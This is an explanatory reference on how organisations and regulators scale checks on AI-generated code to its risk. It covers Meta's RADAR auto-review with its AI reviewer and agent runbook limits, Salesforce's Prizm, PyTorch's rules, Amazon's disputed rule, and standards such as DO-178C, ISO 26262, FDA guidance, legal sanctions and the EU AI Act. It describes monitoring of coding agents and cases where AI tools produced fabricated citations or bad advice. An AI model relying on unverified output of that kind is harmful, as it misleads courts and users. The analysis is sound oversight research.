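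*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that one review session caught 57% of the defects in a set of documents and programs, while three reviewers in separate sessions with fresh contexts caught 84%. The set had only five items, all from the developers' own project. The comparison also changed both the number of reviews and the context. Three independent reviews that each caught 57% would together catch 92%, so the extra reviews alone could explain the improvement.

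The theoretical case for reviewing with a different model is stronger than the measured evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* tested four models from three families on its hidden-rule faults, and detection varied by both family and rule. A second family can therefore help with some faults, but the experiment is too small to show how much. A different model may also have a very different rate of false alarms, as in the astrophysics comparison.

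Kwon (2026) shows in *We Fixed the Scorer First* how easily a small trial can mislead. Kwon compared four arrangements of AI reviewers on the same eight cases to see whether any caught more planted defects without making more errors. An apparent gain disappeared once the analysis stopped treating findings from the same case as independent evidence.

With eight cases, only a very lopsided result could have been statistically significant. Even if one arrangement did better on five cases and tied on the other three, a result at least that one-sided would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Kwon concludes that the design could not reveal an effect, which leaves open whether there was one.

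Asking reviewers narrower questions has helped in some tests and not in others. FaithDetector, which checked a report claim by claim, caught more false claims than the same model did when it looked for any problems, but it also had a description of common errors to work from. In customer service, Advani's checklist of five things to verify made almost no difference to most judges. The AppWorld tests added a reminder that reading data alone can't complete a task that requires changing it. The reminder raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27. A narrow question seems to work best when the answer is in the record and the reviewer has to cite it.

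Making changes simpler is the best-supported way to help human reviewers catch errors. An experiment by Singh and colleagues varied complexity directly and found that greater complexity led people to accept more errors. Size is not quite the same as complexity, but developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also found large changes hard to review. Changes have nevertheless been getting larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and 67% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their pull requests had grown.

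Splitting a large change into small ones can hide faults that exist only in the way the parts fit together. In the database repair described at the start of this reference, the new calls looked right by themselves, so they would have passed a review that didn't include the routine they called. Someone still has to check the assembled result, preferably by running it.

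## How do software organisations match checks to consequences?

Over one year, the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Changes also roughly doubled in length. The share reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) that decides which changes can go ahead without a person reading them.

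*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends varying the checks with the risk, because people can't read everything and approval by a second model may add little independent evidence. A documentation change might need very little checking, while a high-risk change might need separate analysis tools, tests written by people as well as agents, security checks, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users. To apply this, an organisation needs a way to distinguish low-risk changes from high-risk ones before anything goes wrong.

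### How RADAR sorts changes

RADAR first classifies each change by its source. The simplest source is a codemod, a program that makes the same kind of edit in many files, such as replacing an outdated command. If the codemod follows fixed rules, people approve it once and RADAR accepts its changes without examining each one. If it uses a language model, its output can vary, so each change has to pass the later checks.

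Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code. About 3,000 of its changes enter Meta's code each week, 59% of them without human revisions. Each runbook needs its own clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents (severe faults that affect users), few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough accepted changes to make the record meaningful. RADAR limits how many changes a runbook can make in a day, from 10 for a new one to 2,000 for one with a long safe record. It blocks runbooks with words like "test" in their names, so agents can't alter the testing system without human oversight.

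When a person submits a change, RADAR checks the author instead. Most engineers qualify, as does anyone who has made more than 10 changes in the past year, but interns need at least 60 days in the job. The author must also be on a rota of people on call to deal with problems.

Some code always goes to a human reviewer, however safe the change looks. This includes open-source code, code that already requires extra reviewers, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. For changes written by people, RADAR also excludes certain files and any code containing a blocklisted phrase.

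### The Diff Risk Score

The remaining changes, except those made by fixed-rule codemods, receive a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely each is to cause a production incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, developed the score because Meta had grown too large for a central team to decide what was ready for release. The current version uses a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to a label of 1.

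Meta originally used the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when developers could not normally release anything. Meta (2025) credits the score with ending major freezes. Amazon's video service has a similar problem with releases during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) also uses features of the code change to assess the risk.

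RADAR's thresholds are percentiles. A 5% threshold means that a change qualifies only if its score is among the lowest 5%, so a higher percentage is more permissive:

| Source of the change | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% |
| An AI source that Meta has not put on its list of proven runbooks | Safest 20% |
| A runbook on that list, with an established safety record | Safest 50% |

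An agent can have a looser limit than an engineer because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its record is good evidence about its next change. An engineer's record is weaker evidence because the next change may be nothing like the last one.

A percentile threshold doesn't cap risk. If every change became twice as likely to cause an incident and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half would still qualify. The threshold also doesn't predict how many changes will pass. At the latest count, 26.31% of changes passed the first stage of the process for human authors, although the default threshold is 5%. The changes that reach the scoring step may be safer than average, and each part of Meta can set its own threshold. One organisation within the company has set such a loose threshold for automated changes that the score hardly restricts them, which leaves the AI reviewer as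 the main check.

### The AI reviewer and the chance to object

The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. Safe categories include formatting, comments, extra tests and the removal of unused code. Risk signals include logic errors, security weaknesses, slow performance and major restructuring. RADAR accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the reviewer reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the reviewer finds even one risk signal, the whole change goes to a person.

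Adams and colleagues give no evidence that this confidence rating is calibrated, and they don't report what share of faults the reviewer catches. The AI reviewer may also miss some of the same kinds of faults as the agent that wrote the code. The risk score offers more independent evidence because it is based on the effects of past changes after release.

RADAR also requires automatic validation, such as builds and tests, whose results don't depend on a model's judgement. An automated change that passes every check then waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it. The delay is useful only if someone reviews the change, and Adams and colleagues don't say how often anyone objects.

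If a change made by a person passes, the author can release it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that review.

### A low-risk change and a high-risk change

Suppose a runbook for removing unused code deletes a function that nothing else calls. The runbook has a clean record and hasn't reached its daily limit, and the function isn't in an excluded area. The score puts the change among the safest 30%, within the runbook's 50% threshold. The AI reviewer classifies the edit as removal of unused code, with a confidence of 9, and the program still passes its tests. Nobody objects during the delay, so the change becomes part of Meta's code without anyone reading it. If the agent had also edited a neighbouring function and the AI reviewer had suspected a logic error there, the whole change would have gone to a person.

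Suppose an engineer changes how a login service decides when to sign users out. Even if an AI assistant wrote most of the code, RADAR applies the stricter 5% threshold because the engineer submits it. The score puts the change among the riskiest 3%, so it goes to human review.

Because the score is in the top 5%, the change also triggers a process described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). The review page displays a warning, highlights the suspicious lines and adds a reviewer who knows the files. The engineer can clear the warning by getting that reviewer's approval or by adding a way to turn the new code off if it causes trouble. They can also override the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, so the extra check isn't compulsory even for the riskiest changes.

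Paraspatki and colleagues tested this process on 15,794 high-risk changes, choosing at random which ones would go through it. Reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments but spent only 0.97% more time looking at the code. Authors abandoned 13.09% more changes, and 9.56% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. Changes took just 0.45% longer to go from submission to acceptance.

Because assignment was random, the process probably caused these differences. It's less clear that the code became safer, because the trial did not measure incidents. Engineers could avoid the extra reviewer by reworking a change until its score fell, and a lower score might mean only that the change no longer resembled past failures. Engineers had also complained that the extra reviewers often lacked the right background. In a second trial, a new method of choosing these reviewers increased their participation but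 had no detectable effect on the final scores.

### What RADAR's record supports

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and accepted 331,720 of them (62%). Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate.

The two groups differ in risk by design, so these ratios don't show that RADAR catches more faults than human reviewers do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, before RADAR did anything else. RADAR usually selects changes well within the safe end of the scale and excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain much of the fiftyfold gap in incidents. Selection may also explain why the gap in reverts is smaller, because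 Meta trained the score to predict incidents.

Adams and colleagues also count reverts and incidents as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not accept. If every revert and incident came from the accepted changes, their revert rate would be about 54% of the rate for other changes, instead of a third, and their incident rate would be about one thirty-first.

Whatever its cause, the low incident rate is still a good reason to skip human review of these changes. Adams and colleagues publish only the ratios, not the underlying rates. If one in 1,000 other changes caused an incident, about one in 31,000 of RADAR's accepted changes would, even on the less favourable count. By the expected-loss rule, a $40 review that caught every fault would then be worth paying for only if the average incident cost more than about $1.2 million for RADAR's changes, compared with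 $40,000 for the others. Reviewers' time is therefore much better spent on the other changes.

Like revert rates, incident counts miss some faults, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. When several changes arrive close together, it can also be hard to identify which one caused an incident. The calculation leaves out code that works but is hard to maintain, and what colleagues learn by reading each other's work.

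Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents that did occur and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, which would support RADAR. The literal meaning is only that no human reviewer did detect them, which would be expected if nobody reviewed the changes. The footnote adds little evidence on either reading, because Adams and colleagues give neither the number of incidents nor the experts' criteria.

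#### The looser threshold and the time saved

Meta relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety did not decline. They did not assign the two thresholds at random, and they acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but do not give the rate before it.

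Their safety figures also combine the changes reviewed before and after. If half came after, and the incident rate tripled from one-hundredth to three-hundredths of the rate for other changes, the average would be the one-fiftieth they report. The figures therefore can't rule out a substantial increase, though even the higher rate would be low.

The claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%" can't be right as written, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The reduction was about 77% if the claim means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if it means that they took 3.3 times as long. Simple changes would probably have closed faster anyway, so RADAR may not account for the whole difference. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

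Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and recording the faults they find. Comparing incident rates with and without human review would take far longer. If the rates were one in 50,000 changes with review and two in 50,000 without it, a trial would need more than two million changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Keeping people in the review

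Salesforce, which makes business software, responded to a similar surge by trying to make human review easier. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the company's code volume grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, and Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with the changes.

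Salesforce built a tool called Prizm that groups related edits, even when they are in distant files, and points reviewers to security-sensitive code and other higher-risk areas. It also explains why it flagged each problem, so a reviewer can disagree. Prizm helps people decide where to look within a change, whereas RADAR selects which changes they read. Prizm's approach is safer if the tool misjudges a risk, because a person still sees the rest of the change, but it saves less time. Appajodu and Boyapati publish no figures on how many faults Prizm helps people find.

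### PyTorch and code that nobody has read

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has stricter rules for its main code. A team member compiled them in May 2026 in a playbook that partly describes current practice and partly proposes what it should be. When AI-written code takes the place of human-written code, PyTorch (2026) expects the author to read every line and take responsibility for it. The team does not accept AI-written code that nobody has reviewed into the main repository, which holds the library's official code.

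The team does experiment with such code in separate repositories, where mistakes matter less because it can release fixes faster. Even there, a person has to own the code and understand its overall design, and the code has to pass an AI review. It also has to sit behind a boundary designed by people, so the team can throw it away and rewrite it without disturbing the rest of the system. The playbook rules out unreviewed code in public interfaces, because a mistake there is hard to undo once other people's programs rely on it.

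PyTorch would consider accepting unreviewed code into the main repository in one case, though this has no precedent yet. The code would have to come with a reviewed verifier, a program that checks the code's output. For example, solving a large set of equations can take complicated code, but checking a solution only requires putting the numbers back into the equations. If people have carefully reviewed the short verifier and it runs every time, it should reject wrong answers caused by bugs in the unreviewed code.

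With this approach, people closely read a small verifier instead of the program it checks. It works only when a correct answer is easier to recognise than to produce. The verifier checks only the program's output. A program could return the right solution and still delete a file or expose a password, so the unread code would need strict limits on what else it could do.

PyTorch also plans to build its own version of RADAR, but only for maintainers who can already approve changes to the files involved. An identical change from anyone else would still need a human reviewer. The stated aim is to speed up easy reviews without lowering the standard for acceptance.

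### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, a series of outages hit Amazon's shopping site. An outage on 2 March reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had linked a pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages.

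The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The newspaper's claim spread quickly, including through The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the problem to its own systems, which let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The public evidence doesn't settle what the internal documents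 meant, so whether the sign-off rule was company policy remains disputed.

Another reported measure is Amazon's 90-day "code safety reset", which Canadian Occupational Safety says covers about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect customers' ability to do things like order and pay. Engineers changing these systems reportedly need additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks, whether or not they use AI. The reset is therefore compatible with Amazon's denial of new rules for AI users.

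If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered it, because the AI tool supplied advice, not code. Extra checks on critical systems would have had a better chance of stopping it. Amazon also disputes a report that blamed AI tools for a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. GeekWire quotes the company as saying the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning that someone had set access permissions wrongly. Closer code review would do little about excessive permissions.

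### Which changes count as high consequence?

These organisations rely on four main signs that a change needs more checking:

| Sign | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The files or system affected | Meta's exclusions; Amazon's reported reset; PyTorch's rule on public interfaces | Damage that starts in a system nobody listed as critical |
| The predicted chance of an incident | Meta's Diff Risk Score | Rare disasters and failures unlike past ones |
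| The author | Meta's runbook records; PyTorch's planned limit to maintainers; Amazon's disputed sign-off rule | An unusual mistake by a trusted author |
| How easily the change can be undone | Meta's option to turn new code off; PyTorch's replaceable components | Harm that happens before anyone undoes the change |

The expected loss from a change depends on how much an incident would cost as well as how likely it is. Suppose one change has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1,000 incident, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million one. A score based only on probability would rate the first as 100 times riskier, although its expected loss is $10 and the other's is $1,000. Meta's exclusions partly correct for this by keeping some sensitive code out of RADAR regardless of its score.

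A list of critical systems is cruder than a score, because a spelling correction in the payment system gets the same checks as a new way of charging cards. But a list is easy to understand and doesn't require a large history of incidents, which most companies lack. It also doesn't rely on developers to take more care when the stakes are high. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do.

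Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a change helps more in estimating the chance of a mistake than the harm a mistake would do. Meta's 60-day records are useful because each covers a single type of job. The label "AI-assisted" is much less useful because it covers everything from a corrected comment to a rewritten database. It also does little to distinguish between changes if most of them involve AI.

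As with backups, reversing a change does not always undo its effects. Amazon could restore the old version of its code within hours and still not recover millions of lost orders. Meta lets an engineer clear a high-risk warning by adding a way to turn the new code off, but that would do little about a fault that had exposed private messages unnoticed for a month.

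## What do aviation, carmaking, medicine and law require before unchecked output is accepted?

A company that makes aircraft, cars or medicines has to satisfy a regulator or a published standard, and a lawyer has to satisfy a court, whereas a software company can set its own risk tiers and loosen them when its reviewers fall behind. Most of the rules in these four fields are older than AI agents. What they require usually depends on how much harm an error could do and whether anything else would catch it first.

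### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

DO-178C is the main standard for software that flies on civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, and it is still the current version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in its circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) as a way to show that software complies with FAA rules. The European regulator, EASA, has harmonised its guidance, *AMC 20-115D*, with the FAA circular.

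Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess the whole aircraft and give each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The manufacturer must then meet every objective DO-178C lists for that level. An objective is a result the manufacturer must support with evidence, such as code that meets its requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
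|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* explains that independence means someone other than the person who produced an item verifies it. Levels A and B have similar numbers of objectives, but Level A requires far more independent checking. At Levels C and D, the independent objectives concern quality assurance, so the person who wrote the code can also test it.

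The tests become more demanding too. Suppose a program raises the landing gear if the aircraft is airborne, the lever is up and the speed is below a limit. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement, so one test with all three conditions true is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the gear should stay down. At Level A, the tests also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests here.

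DO-330, a companion standard, covers the tools that engineers use. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry group that answers questions about these standards, says in *FTP 1055 Rev 3* that a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. Qualification means showing with evidence that the tool does its specific job reliably enough to replace that process.

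The amount of evidence depends on the software level and on what the tool could get wrong. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, publishes a table of the levels. TQL-1 is the most demanding tool qualification level and TQL-5 the least:

| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
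| Checks the software, and the team uses the result to cut other processes as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An agent that wrote Level A code would need qualification at TQL-1 if the team accepted the code without verifying it, but would need no qualification if the team verified the code in full. For a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, any tools used to build or verify it also need qualification if nobody verifies their output, according to *FTP1009 Rev 6*, another FAS paper.

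A team might instead have a second agent check the first one's code. DO-178C allows a tool to do the work of an independent human checker, but if nobody verified the second agent's output, the team would have to qualify that agent. The standard defines independence by who did the work, not by whether two checkers make the same mistakes, so it doesn't settle whether a second copy of the model that wrote the code would count as independent.

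The FAA's circular predates agents that can write useful code. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), but it mainly concerns machine learning inside aviation systems. DO-178C and DO-330 remain the relevant standards for an agent that writes conventional flight software.

### Cars: how likely is someone to notice the error?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under its second edition, from 2018, engineers work out a tool confidence level (TCL) for each software tool they use. If a malfunction could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error in a safety-related part, the tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. For any other tool, the level depends on how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or detect its errors. High confidence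 gives TCL1, medium gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3.

Suppose an agent writes the code that decides when a car's automatic emergency brake releases, and it confuses miles per hour with kilometres per hour. The agent can clearly introduce a dangerous error, so its level depends on how the team works:

| How the team uses the agent's code | Confidence in catching an error | Level |
|---|---|---|
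| Engineers review every line, and other engineers write tests from the requirements and run them on the car's hardware | High | TCL1 |
| Engineers review some of the code and run an older test suite that covers part of it | Medium | TCL2 |
| The team relies on the agent's own tests and report | Low | TCL3 |

The agent is the same in all three rows. A team can therefore avoid having to qualify it by checking its work thoroughly.

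At TCL2 or TCL3, the choice of qualification method depends on the risk posed by the part of the car. ISO 26262 grades that risk from A to D by how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. A team can cite a tool's past use, evaluate how its maker developed it, validate it by testing it for the intended job, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For grade D, which would probably apply to the brake, the standard most strongly recommends the last two. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to come with evidence that its maker developed it to a safety standard, so the team would probably have to validate it.

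ISO 26262 puts no numbers on "high" and "medium" confidence. In METR's tests of coding agents, described earlier, the test suites rejected 11 of the 12 changes whose main function was wrong. One engineer could call that high confidence, and another could object that the same rate would let through one of every 12 faulty brake programs. A team applying the standard also has an incentive to rate its own checks generously, because a higher rating saves it the work of qualifying the tool.

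ISO published a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It mainly covers AI systems that run in vehicles, such as a model that recognises pedestrians, so it gives little guidance on how to rate an agent that writes ordinary code.

### Medical devices: what happens after the software fails?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to validate the software they use in production and quality management. Its current guidance on how to do this, which is not binding, is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The guidance replaced a version from September 2025 and applies to AI tools as well as conventional software, but not to software that is itself part of a medical device.

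A manufacturer first identifies what each software function is for, then considers the reasonably foreseeable ways it could fail, such as a power cut, even if they are unlikely. A function poses a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably makes the device unsafe.

The FDA illustrates this with two systems that order materials and deliver them to the production line. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should reject any wrong ones, so the risk is not high. In the second, the software also checks the materials and no person does, so the wrong ones could end up in a device and the risk is high.

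The FDA suggests that for a high-risk function, a manufacturer might write test cases with expected results and record what happened in each. For other functions, testers might explore the software without a script and record a summary. The FDA notes that unscripted testing sometimes suits a high-risk function better. In general, it holds that validation should be no more burdensome than the risk requires.

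An agent could therefore need different checks for closely related jobs. Logging customers' complaints would generally not be high risk, but automatically looking for trends in data the manufacturer considers essential to safety would generally be high risk. If the agent missed a pattern of overheating batteries, people might never look at the individual complaints again.

The example of the two factories depends on the person noticing the wrong materials. The FDA reasons that this check "should result in the rejection" of them, but its example includes no detection rate. If the software is nearly always right, someone who has approved 5,000 correct deliveries may not look carefully at the next one.

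### Drugs: influence and consequence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar approach, called a credibility assessment framework, for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

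Risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong answer would be. Here are the FDA's two hypothetical examples:

| | Choosing who needs monitoring | Checking how full vials are |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose | Examines images of every vial of an injectable drug |
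| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Overall risk | High | Medium |

A higher risk calls for stricter performance standards and more detailed documentation. The FDA might ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it might want to know how the company built the model, what data it used and how well the model performed.

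In the vial example, the model's influence depends on which faults the other evidence can detect. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the model misses them all. If staff measure 20 vials per batch, their sample would include an underfilled vial only about 2% of the time. But if a faulty pump had underfilled the whole batch, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. The model's influence is therefore low for faults that affect a whole batch but high for faults in scattered vials.

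The FDA published the framework as a draft in January 2025, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still listed it as pending in July 2026. It excludes uses of AI such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It would cover an agent that decided which patients' results to include in a study, but not one that only corrected the grammar of the final document.

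The FDA's drug centre may issue more guidance. In July 2026 it added to its plans for the year a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. But the centre doesn't have to carry out those plans, and several officials who led the FDA's work on AI have left. Tala Fakhouri, the centre's contact for the draft framework, told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who was leading AI efforts across the agency.

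### A drug company that relied on an agent

The FDA already enforces older rules against companies that accept AI output without checking it. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Michigan, used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records for its homeopathic drugs. In April 2026 the FDA told the company in a warning letter that it had violated a binding rule by not reviewing those documents adequately (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

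Inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known validation was required because the agent had never mentioned it. Someone had to compare the agent's documents with the regulations to find the omission, because checking each statement in the documents would not have revealed it.

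If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. This is stricter than the FDA's guidance for device makers, which lets the amount of checking vary with the risk. One reason may be that the documents governed how the company made its drugs, so an error could affect every batch.

The case is poor evidence of how much harm AI caused, because inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company released drugs without testing them for microbes. The FDA's warning letter was its fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

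### Law: the tool, the task and the court

The American Bar Association, the largest US association of lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer needs to verify independently depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer using a specialised legal tool to suggest ideas may need to check less, especially after good experience with it. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities and courts set the binding rules for lawyers.

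The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to test. If 2% of the summaries were wrong, a lawyer who checked 50 would find no errors about 36% of the time.

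Anything submitted to a court needs more care. Even if the tool has been tested before, the lawyer has to review the AI system's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors, because the lawyer is responsible for each statement made to the judge.

Courts have sanctioned lawyers who file AI-generated citations without checking them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the special master appointed to handle part of the case, found the arguments persuasive until he looked up the decisions. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

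The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) used ChatGPT to improve his draft and ran the result through other AI systems to look for errors, but didn't read it through before filing it. A California appeals court found that, despite the AI checks, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were fabricated, and it fined him $10,000. It refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

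A fine may be a weak incentive by itself. If checking each of 27 citations takes ten minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour, the checks would cost $2,250. For a lawyer who cared only about avoiding a $31,100 fine, checking would save money only if the chance of being fined was above about 7%. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers enough. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case.

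### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act has a more exact rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

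The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where an error would do serious harm. Supporters could reply that waiting for a second person might let a dangerous suspect escape.

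The EU planned to apply this rule from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most duties for the same group of high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator. Requiring them to work "separately" should at least prevent one from just endorsing the other's decision. But the system selects faces because they look alike, so both people may find the same false match convincing. They would be more likely to catch it if one compared the faces and the other checked separate evidence, such as where the identified person was at the time.

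### Where the thresholds come from

The best-documented threshold is the aviation target that each catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. EASA explains the target's origin in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on aircraft system safety. Historical records suggested that operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. That gave a limit of one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all system failures combined. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the limit equally among them gave one in a billion flight hours for each.

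The target therefore combines accident data with a convenient assumption. DO-178C's objectives have less direct support from data. Specialists agreed on them as good engineering practice, and no experiment showed that Level A needs 30 independent objectives instead of 25 or 35. Some descriptions of the standard list a failure rate beside each software level, but DO-178C itself states that meeting a level's objectives doesn't establish a failure rate for the software. Testing alone can't confirm failure rates as low as the target either.

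Every level also depends on someone rating the consequences correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined such a rating in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had classified unintended activation of the MCAS flight-control software as "major", not "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. In the accidents, several alerts went off at once and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

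The other rules rely more on judgement. The FDA states that assessing a model's risk takes expertise and judgement from both the company and the agency. Under ISO 26262, engineers decide how confident they are in their own checks. The AI Act's two-person requirement resembles a long-standing convention in banking and other fields, and the Act gives no error rates for checks by one, two or three people. Court cases show that false citations happen but not how often, because nobody counts the AI-assisted briefs in which every citation was right or a false one went unnoticed.

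The thresholds are still useful, because waiting for good failure data on rare disasters would mean allowing the disasters to happen. Fixed rules also make it harder for a company under pressure to decide that its own product needs less checking. But the numbers should carry less weight than the reasoning behind them, and a threshold that has worked for other tools may not suit an AI agent.

### Do the rules suit tools whose output varies?

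A conventional code generator that handles an input correctly will normally do so again. An agent might write different code each time, and its maker might replace the underlying model between attempts. An engineer who qualified one version would have limited evidence about the next. *Tool Qualification for AI*, an online guide with no named author, also lists opaque decision-making and unexpected kinds of failure among the obstacles to qualifying AI tools.

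In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22 to the EU's drug manufacturing rules. It would bar generative AI from critical uses, along with any model that can give different outputs for identical inputs. In less critical uses, a qualified person would have to make sure that the output was suitable. The annex was still a draft in April 2026, according to *How to Validate AI Tools* (Sharkov, 2026).

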